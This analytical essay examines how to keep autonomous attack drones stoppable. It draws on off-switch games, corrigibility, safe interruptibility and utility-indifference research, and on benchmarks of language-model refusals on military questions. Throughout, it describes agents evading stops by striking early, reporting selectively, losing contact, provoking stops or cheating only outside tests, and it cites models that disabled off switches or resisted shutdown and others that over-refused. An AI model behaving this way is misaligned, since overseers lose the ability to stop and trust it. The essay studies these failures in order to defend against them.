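Garber and colleagues don't consider an abort-only assistant, but its payoff follows from their table. Such an assistant can't run legacy code without permission, but it can discard it. If it discards legacy code and waits when it has modern code, the human allows modern code on version 2.0 and refuses it on version 1.0. The only nonzero payoff is +5, which occurs in a quarter of cases, so the average is 5/4. No other combination of waiting and aborting does better.

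| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always wait | 1 |
| Wait or abort | 5/4 |
| Full discretion | 7/4 |
| Assistant tells the human the type of code, then waits | 2 |

The abort-only rule thus closes a third of the gap between always waiting and full discretion. Aborting prevents the small loss from running legacy code on version 2.0, but it can't achieve the gain from running legacy code on version 1.0, because the human would refuse permission.

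The last row suggests that telling the human more works better than giving the machine discretion. If the assistant can tell the human what it knows, the human runs only compatible code and the average is 2, more than the assistant can achieve by bypassing the human. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. An army worried about obeying mistaken stops should therefore first improve what the drone shows the operator, such as how well the radar signal matches and which features of the truck look wrong.

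This won't help in the last seconds of a dive, when there is no time to send anything. Partial improvements can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues found cases in which adding a limited communication channel, or giving the human better information, made the best plan involve *less* waiting. Better information is valuable in itself, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent without a ban will defer.

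One of their results is that the robot never needs to wait if the human's observations add nothing to its own. This seems to count against the ban, but the condition may not hold for the drone in the valley. Its operator sees the truck only through the drone's camera, but may know things that no camera shows, such as the truce or the route of a friendly patrol. The result also assumes that the robot draws the right conclusions from what it observes, whereas a person can look at the same picture and recognise a bus that the agent has missed.

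### Many decisions instead of one

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the model to a long series of decisions. At each step, the AI chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", while the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". By design, the human can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human is overseeing. The game is therefore built around the AI's power to act without being overridden, which the abort-only rule removes.

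One paper proves that, under certain conditions, if the AI gains by acting on its own at some step instead of asking, the human can't lose by it. The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both the same reward. In a test on a simulated grid where lava had appeared since the AI's original training, the AI and a simulated human learned when to ask and when to oversee, and the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15 percent to zero. In a second test, on tasks with tools such as email and smart locks, language models played both the AI and the human.

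The theorem is about what the AI actually gains, which may differ from what it expects to gain, so it supports giving a trustworthy agent more freedom less strongly than it seems to. The overconfident drone, for example, expects +5 from bypassing and gets −5. The theorem also becomes weak if the AI's and the human's rewards differ. If each departs from a shared reward by up to κ per step, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 40 points, as much as the harm from a wrongful attack in the example.

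Overman and Bayati also give an upper bound on how much oversight can reduce performance on the original task, but it holds only if each correction is nearly as good as the action it replaces. When the correction is a shutdown, the bound applies only if shutting down is nearly the best option. For a drone attacking a radar that is guiding a missile, shutting down may be close to the worst option.

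### Why an agent that may abort seems to break the rules

Research on shutdown usually requires that a robot neither prevent its own shutdown nor cause it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) builds both requirements into the off-switch game by adding an explicit shutdown instruction. The robot must never block its shutdown when told to shut down, or shut itself down when told to stay on. Its preferences about the task must also be independent of its preferences about shutdown.

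A robot can be made to obey a stop order by giving it a bonus for obeying. If an attack is worth between −40 and +10, a bonus of more than 50 always outweighs it. But if 20 attacks are at stake, the bonus has to exceed 1,000, and no fixed number is large enough for every mission. Benavoli and colleagues therefore have the robot compare its options on obedience first and consider the value of the task only to break ties. A robot built this way would never disobey a stop order, however many successful attacks it expected from continuing, so it would meet the abort-only rule.

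The ban on self-shutdown is harder to reconcile with the rule, because the agent may abort an attack that the operator still wants. The ban exists because a robot that prefers to be off will try to get itself switched off and won't do its job. In one example from Carey's game, the designers reward the robot so much for shutting down that it does so even when it is working properly, and the human gets nothing. A weapon with too large a reward for aborting would similarly refuse every attack.

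Most of the conflict disappears if the specification separates aborting an attack from shutting down the agent. A drone that pulls out of its dive and goes back to circling is still switched on and under command. In the terms Benavoli and colleagues use, it has chosen a different way of doing its task and left the shutdown setting alone. The distinction doesn't work for a munition that can abort only by destroying itself. It also doesn't remove the underlying disagreement, since the circling drone has still overruled a human who wanted the attack.

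Other researchers are less worried about AI systems shutting themselves down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the requirement that an agent not cause requests for its own shutdown, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, goes further and explores giving an AI the primary goal of being switched off and useful work as a secondary goal. The AI would then shut itself down if it ever became capable enough to be dangerous. One problem Conitzer raises is that people might come to depend on such a system before it found a way to switch itself off. An army could likewise come to depend on a drone that had never refused an attack, and then have it refuse on the first day of an offensive.

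Part of the usual ban is worth keeping. The agent should be free to abort, but it should never provoke the operator into sending a stop, for instance by showing only the most alarming frame from its camera. An operator's stop lasts longer than the agent's own abort, so an agent that could manipulate the operator would gain a power it isn't granted in the drone's table of authorities, and the operator would be recorded as responsible for the result.

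### What the game leaves out of combat

Waiting carries no penalty in the basic game, but in the valley it uses up time, and the truck may drive away. If waiting loses 1 point in the worked example, the agent would choose to wait only if the operator is right at least 77 percent of the time, up from 69 percent. Benavoli and colleagues found that once asking carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences always avoids supervision, even if the human is perfectly rational. A penalty for waiting therefore strengthens the case for a ban, but it also increases the loss the ban causes.

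The game also ends after one decision, whereas a stopped drone can often attack again. At q = 0.6, the operator's mistaken stops lose 3.6 points per proposed attack. If the army later recovers half of that without also carrying out any wrongful attacks the operator had stopped, waiting is worth 5.6 points, and the ban loses nothing even when the agent's estimates are perfect. The ban therefore loses far fewer points when a drone can circle for hours than when it has a minute of fuel left.

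The human is the robot's only source of information about U, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this matters. With another source, the robot might disable its off switch, gather more information and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists access to another source, an irrational human and an overconfident agent as conditions that can undermine deference. A drone always has another source, because it can fly closer. It might respond to a stop by continuing its dive for two more seconds to get a better look, and by then it could be too late to pull out.

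Real agents and operators may not share a payoff either. A manufacturer that trains an agent to maximise the number of targets destroyed gives it an incentive to ignore stops, however reliable the operator is. Adding up points also measures civilian deaths and lost aircrews on one scale, but an army can't legally offset an unlawful attack with several successful ones.

The worked example's largest omission is the enemy's influence on the operator. It treats the operator's mistakes as random, but the parked bus that can make the agent refuse an attack can also make the operator stop one. If the enemy could provoke a stop on every proper attack, the weapon would achieve nothing, and the loss from the ban would be the full 5 points per attack instead of 1.2.

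## Making a human stop binding on a mission-trained agent

All these payoffs assume that the drone obeys a stop. If programmers write the guidance by hand, they can make it obey with a few lines of code. Many modern agents instead learn their behaviour through *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions in a simulator, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards actions that received higher rewards. A written requirement to obey stops has no effect on this process, so someone has to implement it as a reward, a different learning method or a piece of hardware.

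### When the mission reward makes every stop a loss

Suppose a manufacturer trains the drone with 1 point for each radar truck it destroys and nothing otherwise. The agent can approach a truck in two ways. A slow, high approach hits 95 percent of the time if nobody stops it, and it gives the operator ten seconds to look at the target. A fast, low approach hits only 85 percent of the time and gives the operator two seconds. In training, operators stop 20 percent of the slow approaches but only 4 percent of the fast ones. The average rewards are:

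slow = 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

fast = 0.96 × 0.85 = 0.816

Training therefore favours the fast approach, although it misses more often. Without any stops, the slow approach would score higher, 0.95 to 0.85. The agent can learn this preference by trial and error, without any concept of an operator.

If the agent loses 10 points whenever it continues after a stop, it will learn to obey the stops that arrive. But the fast approach will still have the higher average, because both averages already assume that the agent obeys.

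The manufacturer could instead give the agent *c* points for each stop it obeys. This creates a new problem if the agent can provoke stops, for example by flying low over a bus on its way to the truck. Suppose operators stop 90 percent of those approaches, and 95 percent of the rest hit the target.

| Approach | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.76 | **0.86** | 1.16 |
| Fast | **0.816** | 0.836 | 0.896 |
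| Over a bus | 0.095 | 0.545 | **1.895** |

The agent does best by avoiding stops if it gets no reward for being stopped, and by provoking them if the reward is large. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove a general version of this result for an agent with a shutdown button. In the example, any reward between 0.35 and 0.95 leads the agent to choose the slow approach. But if the fast approach hit 94 percent of the time, the range would shrink to between 0.89 and 0.95, so a reward that worked in one valley could fail in another.

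The mission reward could be improved by deducting points for hitting buses and weather radars, so that the agent would benefit from a stop that prevented such a hit. But the agent would still lose points from any stop that the reward scored as a mistake, including one sent because of a truce that the designers had left out. *The Veto Variable* adds that even a correctly specified concern for human welfare would rule out killing people but not making them less likely to use their veto, since doing so need not harm anyone. That argument applies only to agents that treat their goal as settled, and it is disputed how common those are.

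In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) used four learning algorithms to train very small agents on a grid where a supervisor could freeze the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Two of the four learned to disable the switch. Benavoli and colleagues report that several leading language models of 2025, which are much larger systems, sometimes resisted being shut down.

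### Evading a stop without disobeying it

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagine a system with orders to "defend at all costs" that keeps operating after its commanders recall it. The abort-only rule forbids such open disobedience, and testers can look for it by sending a stop and watching whether the system complies. Because the scenario is invented, it doesn't show how often a real weapon would do this.

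The rule doesn't cover ways an agent can avoid a stop without disobeying one. The agent can drift out of radio contact behind a ridge, report selectively so that the operator sees no reason to send a stop, or strike before a stop can arrive, as the fast approach encourages it to do.

An agent that supplies the evidence for its own permission has an incentive to report selectively. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give the example of a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Humans check 1 percent of the guests, and the robot loses a point for each wrong decision they find. Judging guests honestly by appearance earns about 0.50 points per guest, while giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99. The penalty would have to be nearly 300 points for honest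 judging to earn more. An army that spot-checks its drones' reports would likewise need very large penalties to make honest reporting score higher.

The specification can cover much of this conduct by requiring that the operator *could* have stopped the attack. *Human Control* defines obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Here H = 0 is a request to shut down and S = 0 is a completed shutdown. The "do" means the request is imposed from outside, whether or not the human would have made it. A weaker definition counts only requests that humans actually make, and an agent could satisfy it by ensuring that nobody makes one. Testers should therefore send stops at random moments, including when no operator would.

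*Human Control* also requires the agent to ensure that the human is "vigilant", meaning that the human asks for a shutdown whenever letting the agent proceed would be worse, given the information the human has and how the agent actually behaves. An ideal overseer who knew that the agent tended to leave out buses would therefore distrust a road that looked empty, but a real operator with one second to decide probably wouldn't. The specification therefore has to define what the operator must see.

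| Conduct | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing after a stop | Any stop that arrives before the point of no return ends the attack | Send stops at random moments |
| Striking early | The operator sees the target for at least eight seconds while a stop can still work | Time every run |
| Selective reporting | The operator gets the whole camera feed and a list of all people and vehicles detected near the target | Show the full recording to other people and count how often they would have stopped the attack |
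| Losing contact | The agent dives only with a working link and on a route that should keep it | Compare its contact losses with those of drones that people fly by hand |

The eight seconds are only an illustration, and any such minimum will let some moving targets escape.

A list like this will also have gaps. Soares and colleagues object to adding penalties for particular kinds of deception, because an agent that still benefits from deceiving people will search for a way that the penalties don't cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil. Removing the incentive would be better. The manufacturer should also keep some of the tests out of training, since an agent that earns points for passing a test may learn to pass it without doing what the test was meant to measure.

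### Changing what the agent learns from a stop

Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is a simple way to try to remove the incentive, but Orseau and Armstrong warn in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that deletion is likely to introduce a bias of its own. It does give the right answer in the worked example, because only the 95 and 85 percent hit rates remain.

The training data is biased partly because operators don't stop attacks at random. Suppose 60 of every 100 approaches through haze would hit, and the operator stops 36 of the 40 that would miss. Of the 64 runs left in the data, 60 are hits, a success rate of 94 percent. Approaches through clear air that hit 90 percent of the time look worse, so the agent learns to prefer approaches through haze.

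Orseau and Armstrong's own method, *safe interruptibility*, keeps these runs but changes what the agent learns from them. A stop temporarily imposes different behaviour on the agent, such as pulling up, and the learning algorithm has to avoid counting this against the actions that came before. Two standard algorithms differ in how they value an action:

Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the *best* next action

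Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the next action *actually taken*

Setting γ, the discount factor for later rewards, to 1 keeps the example simple. Suppose continuing a slow dive is worth 0.95 and pulling up is worth 0. When a stop forces the drone to pull up, Sarsa gives the slow approach a value of 0 for that run. Q-learning still gives it 0.95, because diving was the best action available. Over many runs, Sarsa's value for the slow approach falls to 0.76 and the agent switches to the fast one, while Q-learning keeps the slow approach. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it use an action the agent would have chosen itself.

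*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributes the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the behaviour it is following ("on-policy", like Sarsa) or about some other behaviour ("off-policy", like Q-learning). Langlois and Everitt showed that this explanation is wrong, because one on-policy version of Sarsa also ignores interventions. A buyer should therefore ask how the training treats an action imposed on the agent.

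The guarantee holds only in the long run, after the agent has repeatedly tried every action in every situation. The proof also requires the agent to ignore some stops during training, so that it can explore what would have happened. The agent would still ignore about 7 percent of stops after a million steps on one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, with its constant set to 1. This is acceptable in a simulator but not with live warheads. They also say it is unclear whether policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly and are common in robotics, can easily be made safe in this way.

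*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes keeping the agent from detecting that it has been interrupted. Pressing the stop button moves the agent into a simulation, where it continues to collect rewards. If a drone were stopped this way during a dive, other software would have to pull it out.

A simpler option is to train the agent without any stops, freeze its software and add the stop afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong accept that this works, but think the real difficulty is with agents that keep learning while in use. An army can forbid learning in the field, but then its drones can't adapt to a new decoy until somebody retrains them.

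None of these methods gives the agent a reason to remain stoppable. A safely interruptible agent behaves as if nobody will stop it again. If the fast approach hit 96 percent of the time, the agent would choose it and leave the operator two seconds, even with no incentive to evade stops. The minimum viewing time would therefore still have to be a separate requirement.

### Compensating the agent for a stop

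Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, begins with a person who watches an AI with a finger on a detonator. The threat does not guarantee good behaviour, because the AI could take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong's alternative is to make the AI indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that has taken action *a* and then receives a stop gets the usual reward for shutting down plus a correction:

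f(a) = E[mission reward | no stop, a] − E[shutdown reward | stop, a]

The correction compensates the agent for the reward it expected to earn if nobody had stopped it. In the worked example, the slow approach is now worth 0.95 and the fast one 0.85, whether or not a stop arrives. The agent therefore chooses the slow approach, and nobody has to tune the compensation for each valley.

But flying over the bus is also worth 0.95 now, so the agent has no reason to avoid provoking a stop. It can even gain by provoking stops selectively. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that earns 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. If it builds an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, every uninterrupted toss lands heads, the compensation rises to match, and the agent expects 10. A drone that provoked a stop whenever it was about to miss would similarly raise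 its expected reward from 0.95 to 1, and its records would show no misses, only stops that looked like the operator's caution.

The compensated agent also won't give up even a little mission value to keep a human able to stop it. If a route behind a ridge is slightly more accurate, the agent will take it and lose contact. *Human Control* describes a later version, causal indifference, that encourages an agent to prepare for a stop but still gives it no incentive to inform the human properly.

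Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge other weaknesses. They assume that the agent knows the true model of its world, but a drone facing an unfamiliar decoy does not. The compensation is also unstable, because an agent wouldn't expect to lose anything by deleting it.

### Ranking compliance above the mission

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses the same kind of ranking as Benavoli and colleagues, but applies it to other conduct as well as obedience. Nayebi's agent has five scores, for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The weights on these scores are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a safety violation. Finite weights are enough because Nayebi caps the value of the task.

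This is the best match for the specification, since the score for keeping the switch usable would count against a drone that flew behind a ridge. It covers selective reporting less well, because an agent gets the full truthfulness score if every statement it makes is true. It can therefore describe the radar truck accurately and leave out the bus. A weapon would need an additional score that penalises leaving out things the operator needs to know. The deference score also penalises an agent for switching itself off, so an abort must not count as a shutdown.

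In practice, the agent has to learn these scores from examples, and it will learn them imperfectly. Nayebi proves that for a single decision

chance of a safety failure ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. If C is 1 and the planning is perfect, keeping failures below 1 in 1,000 requires a scoring error of no more than 0.00025. That limit applies to the *worst* error in any possible situation, and nobody can measure the worst error of a large neural network by sampling. Nayebi concedes that the remaining challenge is to gather training data that covers enough situations, which is especially hard when an enemy is trying to create new ones.

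### A separate gate on the firing circuit

A firing gate is a small circuit between the agent and the detonator. It has its own receiver and battery and no learned software, so it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. When a valid stop arrives, the gate cuts power to the detonator until the commander lifts the stop, and the agent has no connection that could restore power. The model in *Human Control* allows for this arrangement by separating the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, so that a human can "pull the plug" without the agent's cooperation.

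If the agent disobeyed 1 stop in 100, the gate failed on 1 in 1,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail on 1 stop in 100,000. A shared antenna or battery would remove much of that protection. The gate disarms only the warhead. A 50-kilogram drone can kill people on a bus without exploding, so something still has to steer it away.

The gate prevents most open defiance, but it does nothing until it receives a stop. The operator may not react in time during the fast approach, and won't send a stop at all if the agent has left the bus out of its report. Behind a ridge, the gate can miss the signal just as the agent can. A gate that required a continuous permission signal would solve the ridge problem, but it would let a jammer disarm every drone.

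A timer on the gate could prevent an early strike by keeping the detonator off until the operator's console confirmed that the target had been on screen for eight seconds. But it would not ensure that the picture on the screen was complete. The manufacturer should fit the gate after training, because a gate that blocked rewards during training would give the agent the same incentive to avoid stops.

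### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose testers send *n* stops and the drone obeys them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce this record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A clean record in 300 trials supports a failure rate below 1 in 100, and supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean trials. If the drone disobeys once, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, because a fleet that received 200 stops a year would have an 18 percent chance of disobeying at least one.

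The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Running 3,000 slight variations on one simulated valley provides much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials would, and almost none about how the agent behaves in snow or when it meets a new decoy. Retraining the agent also restarts the count, because the earlier trials tested different software.

An agent can also behave differently in tests than in real use. In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, agents could cheat by exploiting a flaw in a task to earn an extra point, either in a simulation or in reality. A supervisor first simulated the agent's behaviour and aborted the real task if the simulated agent cheated. In all 100 training runs, one algorithm learned to cheat only in reality, so more simulated trials would not have exposed it.

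Some of the 3,000 trials therefore have to be real flights with dummy warheads, and flying all 3,000 would take 300 days at ten flights a day. At ten seconds each, testers could send 3,000 stops to a firing gate on a workbench in a little over eight hours. It makes sense to rely mainly on the gate to guard against open defiance and to use the flights to look for early strikes, lost contact and missing buses.

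## Setting the point at which the agent aborts

A drone that obeys every human order to stop still needs a rule for when to abort on its own. Its sensor data can only indicate how likely it is that an attack is wrongful, so the designer has to choose the probability above which the drone aborts. The drone will abort nearly every attack if this threshold is too low and almost none if it is too high.

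### Deriving the threshold

Let V be the value of a proper attack, L the loss from a wrongful one and p the probability that this attack is wrongful. Aborting is worth 0, and attacking is worth on average

(1 − p) × V − p × L

Aborting is therefore better when

p > V / (V + L)

If L = 99V, meaning that one wrongful attack outweighs 99 proper ones, the threshold is 1 percent.

This is a form of Chow's rule, from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, so that a machine could decline to read a smudged letter when guessing was too risky. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) describe the modern version, in which software declines to answer if the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the loss from declining.

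Like the break-even figure, the threshold changes if the drone can try again. If a second pass would recover 80 percent of the proper attacks that were aborted and none of the wrongful ones, aborting a proper attack loses only 0.2V on average, and the threshold falls to 0.2 percent. The threshold should therefore rise as the drone runs low on fuel and a second pass becomes less likely.

The threshold shouldn't rise without limit, though. In the earlier example of a radar guiding a missile onto a troop aircraft, a proper attack was worth 100 and a wrongful one lost 40. The formula gives a threshold of 71 percent, so the agent would attack a truck even if it was probably a weather radar. The duty to cancel under Article 57 makes no exception for urgent missions, so the specification needs a fixed ceiling on the threshold, whatever the value of V.

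### Counting the operator's approval as evidence

In the example of 1,000 proposed attacks, the operator approved 5 wrongful ones and 902.5 proper ones, so about 0.55 percent of the approved attacks are wrongful. That is below the 1 percent threshold. The agent should start from this figure and adjust it as evidence comes in:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the attack is wrongful than if it is proper. The odds that the attack is wrongful start at 1 to 180.5, and the agent aborts once they reach 1 to 99, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 is enough.

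Suppose the picture is blurred in 20 percent of wrongful attacks and 10 percent of proper ones. A blurred picture is then weak evidence that an attack is wrongful, with a likelihood ratio of 2. Among the approved attacks, about 90 proper ones and 1 wrongful one would have a blurred picture. Aborting them all would be barely worthwhile if L = 99V.

An agent that ignored the approval would start from the base rate of 5 percent, which is five times the threshold. It would therefore abort an attack unless its own evidence favoured a proper attack by a factor of more than 5.2.

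An operator's silence is weaker evidence that an attack is proper than a deliberate approval. If an operator on the loop fails to object to 30 percent of the wrongful attacks, and never blocks a proper one, about 1.6 percent of the remaining attacks are wrongful. At that rate, the agent should abort unless it finds evidence that the attack is proper. It therefore needs to know whether the operator approved the target or merely didn't respond.

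The agent can also count the same evidence twice if the operator approved the target after looking at the same picture. The likelihood ratios should therefore come from scenes that operators approved. Across all scenes, the agent in the example objects to 92 percent of wrongful attacks and 6 percent of proper ones, a ratio of about 15. If it objects to only 40 percent of the wrongful attacks that operators approve, as in the shared-error case, the ratio falls below 7.

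### Making sure that 1 percent means 1 percent

An agent is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 1 in 100 of the attacks it gives a 1 percent chance of being wrongful are wrongful. Chow's rule depends on calibration. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections if the estimated probabilities are wrong.

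Developers could easily cause such an error by training the agent on equal numbers of wrongful and proper scenes, which they might do to give it enough examples of both, since wrongful attacks are rare. Unless they corrected for this, the agent would start from odds of 1 to 1 that an attack is wrongful, instead of 1 to 180.5, and would abort almost every attack.

The agent doesn't need an exact probability for every scene. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule uses only which side of the threshold a case falls on. The agent aborts both an attack with a 30 percent chance of being wrongful and one with a 90 percent chance. Hendrickx and colleagues prefer to set the cut-off from measured error rates when the scores are estimated. For the drone, testers would run the agent on recorded scenes with known answers and count both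 kinds of mistake at many cut-offs. They would then keep the cut-off with the lowest total loss.

Checking the agent's calibration near the threshold takes a lot of data. If a calibrated agent put the probability of a wrongful attack at 1 percent in each of 1,000 scenes, testers would expect about 10 wrongful attacks, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 16.

Calibration also goes out of date. Colijn and Podar warn that accuracy falls as conditions in a conflict move away from those in the training data, for example when soldiers change uniforms. The share of wrongful proposals can change too. If it rose from 5 to 20 percent, about 2.6 percent of the operator's approvals would be wrongful instead of 0.55 percent, and an agent still using the old figure would abort far too rarely.

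Even a well-calibrated agent may give a meaningless probability for something it has never encountered. Software trained to tell military radars from weather radars will also produce a probability for a fairground ride. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, for cases that fall between known categories, from *novelty rejection*, for cases unlike anything in the training data. The drone needs a separate test for each and should abort if either test fails.

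### Who should choose L and V

The ratio of L to V is the number of necessary attacks an army would give up to prevent one wrongful attack. Engineers have no special authority to decide that number. The official who answers for both civilian deaths and lost aircraft should set the permitted range and the ceiling, with legal advice. The commander should choose a setting within that range before launch, because the value of destroying a particular radar depends on the plan. The manufacturer should measure how the agent performs at each setting.

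The operator shouldn't be able to change either number during the mission. Otherwise, an operator frustrated by a refusal could effectively force the attack by lowering L until the agent agreed.

Few commanders will have a ratio in mind, so the software should show them the effects of each setting, such as how many proper attacks in 1,000 the agent would abort. It also makes sense to use different losses for different mistakes. A loss of 19V for hitting an unstaffed weather station gives a threshold of 5 percent, while a loss of 999V for hitting a full bus gives a threshold of 0.1 percent.

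Every abort threshold implies a ratio of how bad a wrongful attack is to how bad it is to lose a proper one, even if nobody has written that ratio down. If the agent aborts at an 8 percent chance that the attack is wrongful, the ratio is 11.5. Some people will object to putting a number on civilian lives, but since any threshold does this, it is better for an accountable official to choose the number than for a programmer's default setting to determine it.

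### Rewards that teach constant aborting or none

If the manufacturer deducts L points for each wrongful attack and gives nothing for a proper one, attacking earns −p × L on average and aborting earns 0, so the agent does best by always aborting. If the manufacturer instead gives V points for each completed proper attack and deducts nothing for wrongful ones, attacking earns (1 − p) × V on average, so the agent never gains by aborting.

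Language models have the second problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that if a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", admitting ignorance is never the best choice. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only if the model's confidence exceeds t. At t = 99 percent the deduction is 99 points, which corresponds to L = 99V.

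In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used this kind of reward to train a small language model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The model received 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer.

| Penalty λ | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost never abstained, and gave about 15 percent wrong answers |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Abstained on 5–10 percent of easy puzzles and 60–95 percent of hard ones, with under 2 percent wrong answers |
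| 10 | Abstained still more on hard puzzles, with under 1 percent wrong answers |
| 20 | Always abstained |

The last row should worry anyone training a weapon. In theory, a model with a penalty of 20 should answer whenever it is more than about 95 percent sure. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while always abstaining earns 0. Training with the higher penalty therefore missed a much better policy, perhaps because early mistakes were penalized so heavily that the model stopped trying before it became good at the puzzles. The drone's penalty would be 99, so even a reward that correctly balances V and L might produce a weapon that never attacks.

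It would be safer to train the agent only to estimate p and use a few lines of ordinary code to compare p with the threshold. A commander could then change the ratio without retraining the agent. Telling a trained model to be careful may not work. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time about penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time, while getting more than 10 percent of their answers wrong.

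### Language models that refuse military requests

Error rates for weapon software are not public, so the closest evidence on wrongful refusals comes from language models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. GPT 5 Nano answered the fewest questions, at 1.5 percent, and DeepSeek R1 the most, at 66.7 percent. The veterans chose realistic questions that they thought a model might refuse, so the results overstate how often models refuse ordinary military requests. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable.

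*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer refusals. It tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, after checking the questions for violent content. No model refused more than 1.7 percent. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3 percent, compared with 26 percent of the veterans' questions. Terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some of the refusals, even though the questions were about using force lawfully.

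A weapon should be judged by whether it refuses the right orders. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and found refusal rates from 0.7 to 18.4 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro refused most often. Claude Opus 4.6 refused less than half as often but complied with the law more often, in 92 percent of the decisions where a legal limit applied.

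Refusal and legal compliance have a correlation of about 0.7 across the nine models Li and colleagues tested, so their conclusion that the two are completely decoupled is too strong. The smallest models rarely refused and often broke the law. The paper's regional comparison is more convincing. All three closed commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused a scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence and legal dilemmas were similar.

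Models can also refuse too little. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports a test in which eight models received 322 requests designed to elicit violations of the law of war. Most refused more than 90 percent, and GPT-4o refused more than 98 percent. But in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o and two other models command countries in 90 simulated crises, and all three chose to strike civilian targets. Gemini-2.5 averaged the fewest such strikes, at 0.9 per simulation, and LLaMA-3.1 the most, at 3.5. GPT-4o could evidently recognise an openly unlawful request and still choose an unlawful strike from a list of options.

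These models answer written questions, and developers trained most of them for the general public, whereas the drone's agent interprets sensor data. Their refusal rates therefore can't predict the drone's. They do show that refusals can depend on superficial details, which an army can test for with pairs of scenes. If two scenes differ only in something irrelevant, such as the region or the colour of the truck, the agent should make the same decision in both. If the only difference is that a civilian bus replaces an army bus, its decision should change.

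### Aborts staged by the enemy

An enemy who knows what makes the agent abort could park a bus next to the radar truck, paint a red cross on the truck, or force civilians to stand nearby. A false red cross leads the agent to abort when it shouldn't. If civilians are present, aborting may be right, because the enemy's crime doesn't remove their legal protection.

Suppose half of all wrongful targets carry a red cross, and 1 in 1,000 proper targets do. The likelihood ratio is then 500, and seeing a red cross raises the chance that an approved attack is wrongful from 0.55 percent to about 73 percent. If the enemy paints crosses on 30 percent of its radar trucks, the ratio drops to 1.7 and the chance to 0.9 percent. An agent that applied Chow's rule mechanically would then attack vehicles marked with a red cross, including real ambulances.

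A protected sign should therefore cause an abort whatever the result of the calculation. The operator and the commander can then look for evidence that is harder to fake. For example, a truck that is guiding a missile is a military target whatever is painted on it, and its radar signal can reveal this. If they can establish that the cross is false, they can correct that fact and issue a new order. This takes time, and the enemy will sometimes gain from the delay.

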